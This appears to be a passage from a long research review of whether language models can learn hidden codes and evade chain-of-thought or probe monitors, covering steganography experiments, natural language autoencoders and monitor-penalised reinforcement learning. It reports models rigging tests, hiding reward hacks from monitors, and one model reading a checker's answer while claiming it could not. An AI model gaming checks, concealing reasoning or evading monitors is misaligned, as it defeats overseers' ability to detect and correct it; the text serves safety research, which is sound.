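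### One bit in a film review

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had already shown that a language model can be taught a specific code. In *Some negative steganography results*, he tested whether reinforcement learning could get a model to find a code by itself. The message was a single bit, "red" or "blue".

Roger first fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, on short film reviews that each began with "This review is red" or "This review is blue", chosen at random. He then trained this model as a sender, together with a receiver, a small language model called BERT. The sender got the colour sentence and the start of a review, and wrote the rest. The receiver got the review without the colour sentence and had to predict the colour. Roger trained the sender with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method based on the score-function estimator, using the receiver's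 accuracy as the reward. The receiver took ten steps of ordinary supervised training for every step of the sender.

Training used 25,600 reviews, in 200 steps of 128. The receiver's accuracy never rose above 50%. Roger got the same result when he relaxed the penalty that keeps the sender close to its starting behaviour, and when he changed how much training the receiver got. The reward didn't require concealment, so a sender that wrote "red" or "blue" in the review would soon have scored almost perfectly, but the sender didn't learn to do that either.

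Two controls did succeed, showing that the training could amplify something the model already did. In one, Roger inserted colour-related words into some of the reviews used for the initial fine-tuning. The sender learned to use such words more often, and the receiver learned to rely on them. In the other, he rewarded GPT-2-large for positive reviews, and it quickly wrote more of them.

The one-bit example from the theory suggests why it couldn't do more. Roger's pair started with an uninformative message and a receiver that ignored it, so neither side had much signal to learn from. By the earlier formula, a batch of 128 reviews gives a signal as large as its noise only if the receiver already follows the right cue about 54% of the time. Over all 25,600 reviews, 50.3% would be enough, but only if the receiver kept responding to the same cue. A receiver trained on uninformative reviews probably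 keeps changing which accidental cues it follows. The inserted colour words made the message informative and gave the receiver a consistent cue to learn.

### Sorting answers by age

Ryan Greenblatt ran the other experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much more capable model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't offer ordinary reinforcement learning, so he approximated it by selecting good samples:

1. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered instructions that began "I am under 40 years old" or "I am over 40 years old".
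2. He trained a classifier, also based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 500 examples to tell from the instruction and the answer whether the user was over 40.
3. He kept answers that the classifier got right and in which GPT-4-Turbo found no obvious hint about age, and trained the sender on 500 of these.

He repeated the cycle until performance levelled off, after six rounds. The classifier's accuracy was never significantly above 50%. When he removed the GPT-4-Turbo check, the sender learned to give obvious hints and accuracy rose above 70%. This control is more informative than the inserted colour words because it removes only the need for concealment.

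A commenter objected that neither experiment had a positive control, a version in which similar training does produce a hidden code. Without one, a faulty set-up might explain the failures. For example, the methods that keep a model close to its starting point might erase a faint signal. The commenter found it implausible that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't learn such a simple code, and suggested finding a set-up that works and then removing its parts one by one. The reply conceded that the selection scheme was quite weak and perhaps badly tuned, and that this was probably the main cause of the failures.

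I think the objection mostly succeeds.

The controls show that the training could amplify an obvious cue, but this is little evidence that it could amplify a faint one. Roger had spent only a couple of days on the work, and he expected better training to succeed. In October 2024 he added a note about positive results from similar set-ups, where the learned schemes were easy for people to understand. He suggested that the hidden message was more naturally connected to the visible text in those set-ups. Later work also obtained simple substitutions in toy tasks, but with difficulty, and *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* identifies exploration as the bottleneck.

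The results from Roger and Greenblatt fit the premise that codes in text are hard for training to find. But neither trained a vector channel on the same task, so the results don't measure how much easier it would have been to find a code in a vector.

### Describing activations in words

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method tests the same premise on a far larger scale, although its purpose is to make hidden states readable. They trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to pass activations through English text. Roger and Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.

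A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The quality of the reconstruction serves as a substitute.

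If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, both parts learn to reduce the squared error $\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average.

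The reconstructor and the verbalizer get different training signals. The reconstructor receives the description as a fixed input, so backpropagation can calculate how to change its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it samples, and no gradient passes from the reconstructor back through those words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer learns by GRPO, with higher rewards for smaller errors. Havrylov and Titov divided training the same way in their REINFORCE experiment, but their symbols started without meaning, whereas a verbalizer starts with English.

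This objective doesn't favour English over a private code, and a code that packed more information into each token would earn a higher reward. The reward is also much more informative than the right-or-wrong score in most reinforcement learning, because it measures how well the text conveys thousands of numbers. If reinforcement readily produced codes in text, they should appear here.

### Garbled text without a warm start

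In some early runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't first teach the two parts of the system to describe activations. The descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. Training with reward on sampled tokens had produced a code that the reconstructor could use but a person couldn't read.

One likely reason this worked when Roger's experiment failed is that an untrained verbalizer's nonsense already varied with the activation. The reconstructor could then learn from it by ordinary regression, which gave the verbalizer something to improve. In the one-bit example, this variation corresponds to starting with $a$ above zero. Roger's reviews didn't vary with the colour, so his receiver had nothing to learn from.

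This was encoding rather than steganography, and a warm start prevented it. Claude Opus 4.5 summarized many text snippets, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

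Training also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its starting behaviour. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this as a trade-off between the reconstruction reward and staying close to the initial writing style. They point out that the warm start and the penalty, not the reconstruction objective, keep the descriptions in fluent English.

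### Rewriting the descriptions

Paraphrasing should destroy a code that depends on the choice between equivalent phrases, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each caused only a small drop in reconstruction quality, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions caused a larger drop, but those edits also remove ordinary information.

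*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar tests on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

| Change to the description | Score | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" | 0.72 | 85% |
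| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the meaning of the content words far more than on the exact phrasing. The damage from shuffling is harder to interpret, because word order carries much of an English sentence's meaning and could also carry a code.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that another released Qwen autoencoder had not developed a private dialect, contrary to what Denamganaï had predicted before the test. When an outside model rewrote the descriptions, the median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in the description of a different activation did. About 5% of rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and Denamganaï could not tell from the text which ones would. The outside model's wording also degraded the reconstruction slightly more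 than comparable substitutions by the verbalizer itself, so a small private component may remain. The outside model belongs to the same family as the autoencoder, so the test could have missed a convention that both inherited from pretraining.

### Codes made of false statements

Paraphrasing preserves what a description claims, so it can't reveal a code in the claims themselves. If training has led the verbalizer to write "market" for a forest and the reconstructor to decode it that way, the reconstructor may still recover the forest from a paraphrase that says "marketplace".

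Dingeto found codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. The stories followed a template with five blanks, such as a name, a place and an object, so Dingeto could check whether every statement about them was true. One story was about Mia in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer placed her at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing either false word lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was using both. Such codes developed in all five runs with standard training.

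To check that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

This contradicts a strong version of step 1, since reward produced codes in fluent text without anyone asking for them. But the search was easy because there were only 12 possible places. A verbalizer guessing evenly would try each one about once in 12 attempts, while the rare code word in the theory section appeared once in 10,000. The codes also disappeared in all five runs where Dingeto had trained the underlying model to keep the relevant facts easy for a linear probe to read.

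In the released Qwen autoencoder, by contrast, most of the false details are probably inventions rather than hidden messages. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. A claim that doesn't affect the reconstruction can't carry a message to the reconstructor. But 2% is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence, and many tiny effects could add up.

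Denamganaï reports a similar insensitivity to truth. True descriptions scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but better than versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. One false version differed only in replacing "trademark" with "copyright". On average, making one claim false increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

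### Starting from implausible descriptions

Zhang and Turner, whose work Denamganaï summarises, tested what happens when the starting text is false. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries from Claude and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After reinforcement, the two were almost equally accurate, with an FVE of 0.70 for the one trained on ordinary summaries and 0.68 for the one trained on false ones. A language model then judged whether the autoencoders' statements were plausible given the original text.

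| Starting descriptions | Plausible statements before reinforcement | Plausible statements after reinforcement | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

At the end, 99.3% of the statements from the second autoencoder were still implausible. The ordinary version was only slightly better, at 92.4%. Denamganaï notes that the experiment doesn't establish how reliable the judge is.

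One explanation is that reinforcement stays close to its starting text, though this seems to happen mainly where sampling rarely produces a better alternative, as step 1 would predict. The false version barely became more truthful, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the style of Claude's summaries persist throughout training. However, the ordinary version lost almost two thirds of its plausible statements, and the writing quality of Anthropic's descriptions declined steadily. When Zhang and Turner added the same irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, reinforcement removed it in fewer than 100 steps. A model can easily leave out a useless sentence by chance and be rewarded for it, but replacing a whole system of false statements with true ones, or with a new code, requires many coordinated changes.

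The other explanation, which Šekrst and Geld argue for, is that a sentence can describe an activation wrongly and still contain enough information to reconstruct it accurately. This needn't involve a code. Even Claude's deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last word of the original text correctly, and many of the false statements were on a related theme. A few accurate details like these might account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. It is also possible that the reconstructor learned what each kind of false statement tends to indicate, which would be much closer to Dingeto's codes. Testing the false descriptions with an independent reconstructor would help distinguish these two possibilities.

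Denamganaï describes a related test by Anurin, who gave descriptions from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but the switch reduced accuracy by an amount equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement. Some of that gain may therefore depend on private conventions, but it may also reflect real differences between the models' activations.

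Both explanations seem partly right. The first supports the premise, but much of the protection comes from the warm start and the penalty for drifting, which developers choose to include. The second means the rewriting tests can't rule out hidden information in general, because they only detect codes in the wording. Anthropic's descriptions do contain useful, true information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and Anthropic reports that auditors found a model's implanted motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% with other tools.

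### What current models can hide

Recent evaluations mostly measure whether models can use a code, which is a separate ability from finding one. *NEST* (Karpov, February 2026) tested 28 models on hiding a sequence of numbers in the first letters of an ordinary answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got 92% of them right and the whole sequence right in 54% of attempts. With 16 digits, it got 29% right and never the whole sequence. Several models also made a total of 83 attempts to hide working mathematical reasoning, and all failed. Average accuracy on the number task rose from 43% to 55% between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so these results may understate what newer models can do.

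*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) warns that such scores depend on how success is measured. If researchers only check whether a second model recovers the message, they miss valid codes that this model fails to read, and they can also count false successes. In one case, an edit changed the hidden message from "me" to "ne", but the decoder still returned "me".

In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues reported training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning, with the code described in the prompt. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messaging within about a hundred steps. This is close to the positive control that Roger's experiments lacked, although the model is also far stronger than GPT-2-large. The results suggest that reinforcement can readily teach a model to send hidden messages when the prompt supplies the code.

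Hidden reasoning was much harder. On ordinary cover texts, the model encoded only 69% of intermediate values correctly after 760 training steps, where chance is 50%. The exception was a packing puzzle whose answers involve many arbitrary choices, which leave room for a code, and accuracy there reached 100% within about twenty steps. When the reward depended only on the final hidden answer, the same model stayed at chance, but the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30 and used the code for its intermediate steps without being directly rewarded for it. The code was still given in the prompt, so the larger model only had to learn that using it helped.

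## Experiments in which a monitor's verdict enters training

A hidden code is hard to learn partly because both a sender and a receiver have to learn it. A model that only has to get past a monitor can do something simpler and leave out the incriminating sentence. When researchers added a monitor's verdict to the reward of models that reason in text, the models often learned to do this. No gradient passes from the verdict back through the sampled words in these experiments, so the results are evidence against any version of the argument in which evasion depends on reasoning in vectors.

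### From watching to rewarding

The best-known case is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). The models worked on coding tasks and sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means getting the reward in a way the developer didn't intend, such as by rigging the tests. At first, the monitor's verdicts weren't used in training. As Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Learning to Be Monitored*, a monitor that could read the chain of thought detected reward hacking better than one that had only the actions and outputs.

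Baker and colleagues then used the monitor as a training signal. According to a July 2025 research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, the model continued the unwanted behaviour but learned to do it in a way the monitor couldn't detect. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against training the chain of thought to look good.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) followed the same process step by step in small open models, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They set up three tasks, each with a loophole:

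- In a set of simple Python problems, the model could see two of the three unit tests, so it could pass by hard-coding the answers to those two.
- In a set of hard maths problems, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
- In a translation task, the model had to restate theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. It earned the reward for anything that compiled, including a "theorem" that says nothing.

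The models had 7 billion parameters. The monitor, a language model of the same size, read the prompt and the chain of thought and added to the reward when it judged a solution honest. On the Python and maths tasks, the researchers helped the model discover the loophole, either by fine-tuning it on a few examples or by hinting at the loophole in the prompt.

On the Python problems, the penalty seemed to work for about the first 400 of the 1,500 training steps, as hacking declined. Then the model learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor, and the hacking came back. On the other two tasks, hacking grew more slowly with the monitor's verdict in the reward than without it, but the monitor's accuracy fell further.

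Monitor pressure wasn't necessary on those two tasks. When trained with the task reward alone, the models learned to write what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that used the loophole.

A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), starts from a Python model that had trained against a monitor. The researchers picked this model because it hid its failures well. Hacks made up 86.3% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. The monitor flagged a higher share, 2.9%, of the solutions that weren't hacks, so a flag had become weak evidence that a solution was honest.

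### Why omission is easy to learn

A model that rigs the tests ordinarily samples chains that omit the rigging far more often than chains that mention it in code. Anwar and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem. If a model mentioned the rigging in 90% of its chains, a group of 16 rigged attempts would include at least one chain that doesn't mention the rigging 81% of the time. If it mentioned the rigging in 99% of its chains, that would happen 15% of the time. A code word with a probability of $10^{-4}$ in any one chain would appear in only 0.16% of such groups.

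The silent attempt then earns both the task reward and the monitor's approval, so training reinforces it immediately. In the one-bit example, an unresponsive receiver slowed learning, but that problem doesn't arise here because the decision to rig the tests can reach the final code through attention. The monitor is the only reader whose reaction changes the reward, and it can already interpret plain English.

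The models' final chains also seem to omit the real reasoning or replace it with a cover story, rather than encode it. A judge model scored them from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained the reasoning needed for the answer). Legibility was at least 3.95 on all three tasks, with or without the monitor's reward. Coverage was as low as 0.81 on the Python problems and 0.97 on the Lean task. Adding the monitor's reward raised coverage on the Python and maths problems even though the monitor's accuracy fell, probably because a detailed false account looks complete. A high coverage score therefore doesn't rule out concealment.

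Omission differs from a message in an unread direction in how much a better reader could help. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought and $Y$ whether the solution is a hack. The mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ measures how much the chain reveals about $Y$ beyond what the prompt reveals. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most

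$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)},$$

with information measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the chain carries 0.005 nats about the hack, no monitor can gain more than ten percentage points from reading it. Pure omission brings the information to zero, so a more capable monitor reading the same text gains nothing. If a continuous thought carries the plan in directions that a text decoder misses, a better reader of the same thought could still find it. In this respect omission in text is the worse problem, although a probe on the model's activations might help in both cases.

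However, a model can leave out only what it doesn't need to write down. Fu and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues showing that evading monitors is harder for models when the task requires computation in the chain of thought. This fits the depth limit on what attention can carry past the text.

### Penalties on the answer alone

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* found that keeping the monitor away from the chain of thought, as Baker and colleagues advise, may not be enough to prevent obfuscation. The researchers used REINFORCE to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects activate a detector. The reward penalised the word "detector" in the answer but not in the chain of thought. In some runs, the word disappeared from the chain of thought as well.

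A second task came closer to concealment. The model had to submit a grid puzzle solution to a checking program, but the researchers had shifted the stored answer so that honest solutions always failed. The model could pass only by editing the program or reading the answer from it. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the chain of thought too, but the model kept reading the answer from a variable of that name and performed just as well. When a language model judged whether the output mentioned reading the checking program, such mentions became rarer in both the output and the chain of thought. In most attempts, the model read the program and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't.

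The researchers call this feedback spillover, and the gradient shows one way it can happen. If $z$ is the chain, $o$ the output, $r(o)$ a reward that depends only on the output and $\beta$ a baseline, the training signal is

$$\mathbb E\big[(r(o)-\beta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)\big)\big].$$

The first term inside the second bracket makes a chain more likely whenever the output that follows it earns a high reward. Suppose half of all chains mention the detector, and 60% of the answers after those chains mention it too, compared with 20% after the others. With a penalty of 1 for each answer that mentions the detector, the average rewards are −0.6 and −0.2. The overall average is −0.4, so training makes chains that mention the detector less likely and the others more likely, even though the penalty applies only to answers.

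A second possible route is that the same weights produce the chain and the output, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. The researchers tried separate models for the two, an idea from the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. This sometimes kept "detector" in the chain, but the results varied a lot between runs.

These are toy tasks, and a missing word doesn't always mean that information is missing, because a model can solve the detector puzzle openly while calling the device something else. The judge penalty also lowered the pass rate at first, by 11 percentage points after 10,000 attempts compared with training without it. But in one run of 40,000 attempts the pass rate rose to 87%, against an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, and the judge found almost no mention of the checking program in the chain. The drop in pass rate may therefore shrink with more training. *Monitorability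 Is Trainable*, by Anwar and colleagues, also cites later work by Hadida and colleagues in which concealment learned from output supervision generalised to unseen tasks.

A monitor's verdict can influence training even if it is never part of the reward. Korbak and colleagues describe developers who use a monitor to find reward hacks and then fix the training tasks that allowed them. Over many training runs, this may select for hacks that the monitor doesn't detect.

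Concealment can also come from what a model learns about monitoring. Haskins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, on synthetic documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. Other documents described a chain-of-thought monitor and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected concealment. None of the documents showed disguised reasoning, and no reward applied to the chain of thought. In a reproduction by Anwar and colleagues, when a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials.

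### Probes in the reward

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach models to produce activations that some probes missed, even though no gradients passed through any probe. Other probes kept working.

A reward can therefore teach a model to get information past a monitor without a differentiable path, whether the monitor reads text or activations. These results don't rule out the weaker claim that a differentiable path makes this easier.

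A comparison by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, bears directly on that claim. They used probe scores to discourage unwanted behaviour, including reward hacking. Suppose a model samples a text $\tau$, and a probe gives its activations a score $q$ that training should lower. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[q] = \mathbb E\big[q\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big] + \mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta q\big].$$

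The first part, the score-function term, makes low-scoring texts more likely. The second, the pathwise term, changes the activations behind a given text so that the same words get a lower score. A developer can drop the second part by treating the score as a constant during the update.

Fel and colleagues found that training could suppress reward hacking while preserving honest performance. The original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. When gradients did pass through the score, the original probe got much worse at detecting hacks, even though training had suppressed the hacking. This is the best available evidence that gradient training can hide information more easily in continuous thoughts than in sampled tokens, because the comparison changes the path of the training signal and not the kind of model.

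But a new linear probe fitted to the trained model restored detection, so the information was still easy to find. A decoder-based monitor that always applies the same output table isn't refitted in this way. The models reasoned in text, so the experiment doesn't show how continuous thoughts would respond.

A new linear probe isn't always enough either. Fel and colleagues equalised an image model's average activations for pictures with land and water backgrounds, then measured how well probes could still tell the backgrounds apart (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the treated layer, the original linear probe scored 0.44 and a refitted one 0.59, but nonlinear probes scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could distinguish the backgrounds again. The information had moved from the averages into how activations vary around them, where a linear probe can't detect it but the next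 layers could still use it.

Probes can also become outdated when their scores play no part in training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Nabi in which a refitted probe stayed accurate after GRPO, but the direction it had to read had rotated. It also cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which refitted probes for hacked code still worked after reinforcement learning, while those for deception in general did much worse. An old probe's failure is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that training taught the model to evade it.

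### Internal signals that improved behaviour

Rewards based on a model's internals can also do what developers intend. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims, in the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each one, and other probes scored the result. These scoring probes were trained on the judgments of a larger model that could search the web, and they cost about 90 times less to run than that model.

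The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model and did as well on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without corrections. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and 13 came from the corrections resolving false claims. Most of the reduction therefore depends on continuing to use the probes after training.

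During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its score only by writing different words, not by changing its own activations while writing the same words. A model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. Fel and colleagues also used a frozen copy when they trained a model to be less harmful. At equal usefulness, the frozen copy led to less harm than the continuously updated probes they tested, and harmfulness remained easier to detect in the trained model.

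A frozen copy of the original model would be harder to use with continuous thoughts. It can read ordinary text from any model, but it may misinterpret vectors from a model that has changed during training.

### Training the chain of thought to be informative

Some rewards make written reasoning easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues added one that measures how strongly an output depends on the particular chain before it. For each output $o$ with chain $z$, they compare its probability after that chain with its average probability after all $n$ chains sampled for the same prompt:

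$$\log \pi(o\mid x,z)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o\mid x,z_k).$$

If an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.05 after each of 15 others, this comes to about 2.1. If a generic cover story makes the output equally likely after every chain, the value is zero. With this reward added, the Python model unlearned its hacking despite the pressure from the monitor. Hacking never emerged on the maths problems, and on the Lean task it became less common but didn't go away.

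This reward doesn't distinguish between plain words and a private code, since both can make an output predictable from its chain. *Monitorability Is Trainable* therefore adds a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain, so that giving old words new meanings becomes costly. Anwar and colleagues applied both to the Python model that had learned to hide 98.6% of its hacks:

| Python model | Hacks | Honest passes | Hacks caught | Non-hacks flagged |
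|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training against the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After adding the information reward | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After adding the information reward and the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The repair needed no hack labels or monitor feedback. Most of the increase in honest passes came from the model writing different chains. Given those chains, the old model would also have written correct code. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model switching to honest solutions rather than confessing to its hacks. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

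Fu and colleagues rewarded disclosure more directly. They gave models information or pressure that might change their answers, and trained them to describe its influence in the chain. One of their three training methods was reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how a judge assessed the chain and answer. All three methods generally made the influence easier for other monitors to detect. The size of the gain is uncertain because a model sometimes gives the suspicious answer even without the added information or pressure, and a monitor's correct detections may include those cases, so Fu and colleagues report an upper and a lower bound. For one model and type of hint, a method other than reinforcement learning raised the upper bound by 12.45 points and lowered the lower bound by 6.22.

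Reinforcement learning can also improve monitorability when the monitor's verdict is not part of the reward. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) rewarded two small models only for correct answers and the right format. They measured monitorability by multiplying the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught by the share of other answers that it correctly did not flag. Over the first 300 steps, this score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data, with the largest gain from instruction-following tasks. Over the next 500 steps, it rose by at most 0.09, and it fell by 0.04 with training on maths. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, not to the answer depending more on the written reasoning.

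These results make it hard to predict concealment only from whether a model reasons in text or in continuous thoughts. Text models concealed more when the reward penalized visible evidence of hacking, and sometimes when the reward ignored the chain of thought. They concealed less when the reward tied the chain of thought to the output or favored disclosure.

### Tokens and vectors under the same pressure

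None of these experiments involved training a text model and a latent reasoning model against the same monitor. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) come closest in their choice of models. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, they use versions of one small base model that reason in words or in continuous thoughts on the same tasks. But they didn't train any version to evade a monitor, and they describe the effect of such training as an open question.

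A fair test would use one base model and one set of tasks with a known loophole. In one arm the monitor would read the written chain of thought, and in the other it would read text decoded from the continuous thoughts. The monitor would need to start equally accurate in both, because if it already missed most hacks in the decoded text, training would have little left to hide. Researchers would then add the same penalty to both arms and count the attempts before the monitor misses half the hacks. A third arm could send the gradient of the monitor's score directly into the continuous thoughts, which would separate the effect of using vectors from the effect of the training signal. Each arm would also need a copy trained without the penalty, since some text models concealed their hacks under the task reward alone. Probes trained afterwards could show whether the plan to hack was still present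 in the thoughts or the model had stopped hacking.

The choice of task matters most. If the secret is a single decision, both models can send it through attention, so the test might find no difference even if vectors make longer plans much easier to hide. Exploiting the loophole should therefore take more dependent steps than fit within one pass through the layers, so that the text model has to write some of them down. The test also needs a latent model that can learn the task from rewards. The weak results of reinforcement learning on Coconut-style models suggest that this may be the hardest requirement to meet.

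## Measurements on latent reasoning models

Researchers can look for hidden information directly in the continuous thoughts of Coconut and several similar models. The results are easy to misread because "the thoughts are interpretable" can mean that a thought decodes to sensible text, that the model uses what the text describes, or that the thought carries nothing else. A decoder-based monitor is reliable only if all three are true. There is good evidence that thoughts decode to sensible text in some small models, mixed evidence that the models use what the text describes, and very little evidence about whether the thoughts carry anything else.

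### Models that barely need their thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) began *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* by testing whether models need their continuous thoughts, since we can't learn much about how a model reasons from thoughts it ignores. They trained GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, each with Coconut and with a second method called CODI. CODI teaches one model to solve problems both in writing and in continuous thoughts, and trains a key hidden state to be similar in the two modes.

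Each model normally produced six thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the thinking short after zero to five thoughts and checked whether the answer changed. On ProsQA and a simpler logic test called PrOntoQA, the models almost always gave their usual answer with no thoughts at all, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. The thoughts mattered more on GSM8k maths problems. In an earlier workshop version, Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the GPT-2 models generally settled on an answer after half to two-thirds of their thoughts.

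To find out why Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, reason in writing, or reason in continuous thoughts, all with the same weights and data. On both logic tests, using continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering immediately, so Coconut's lead probably came from its training rather than from reasoning at test time.

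Thoughts also helped little on GSM8k. Compared with answering immediately, they raised accuracy by 5.9 points in one of the four models and by 0.9 in another, and lowered it by 0.3 and 2.4 in the other two. Written reasoning was more accurate than thoughts in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. The design came from an earlier research sprint on a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B. The sprint found a clearer benefit, as accuracy was 41.6% with thoughts and 36.7% without. It used a different mix of training data, which may explain the difference.

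In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the thoughts from four GPT-2 models. Two were controls. One used learned pause tokens instead of feeding hidden states back, and the other was a Coconut model whose training sometimes jumped to other stages of the curriculum.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8k, with thoughts | GSM8k, without |
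|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The GSM8k results depend partly on what else each model has learned to do. Coconut's 7.7% is well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues reported for a model trained to answer immediately, so some of the drop probably comes from the model being in an unfamiliar situation. The mixed-stage model did better without its thoughts, perhaps because it wrote out its steps, as it had learned to do in some stages of training.

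### What the thoughts decode to

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning steps only on GSM8k, where the thoughts have some effect. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the output table to Coconut's hidden states, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order, each as the top token at its position.

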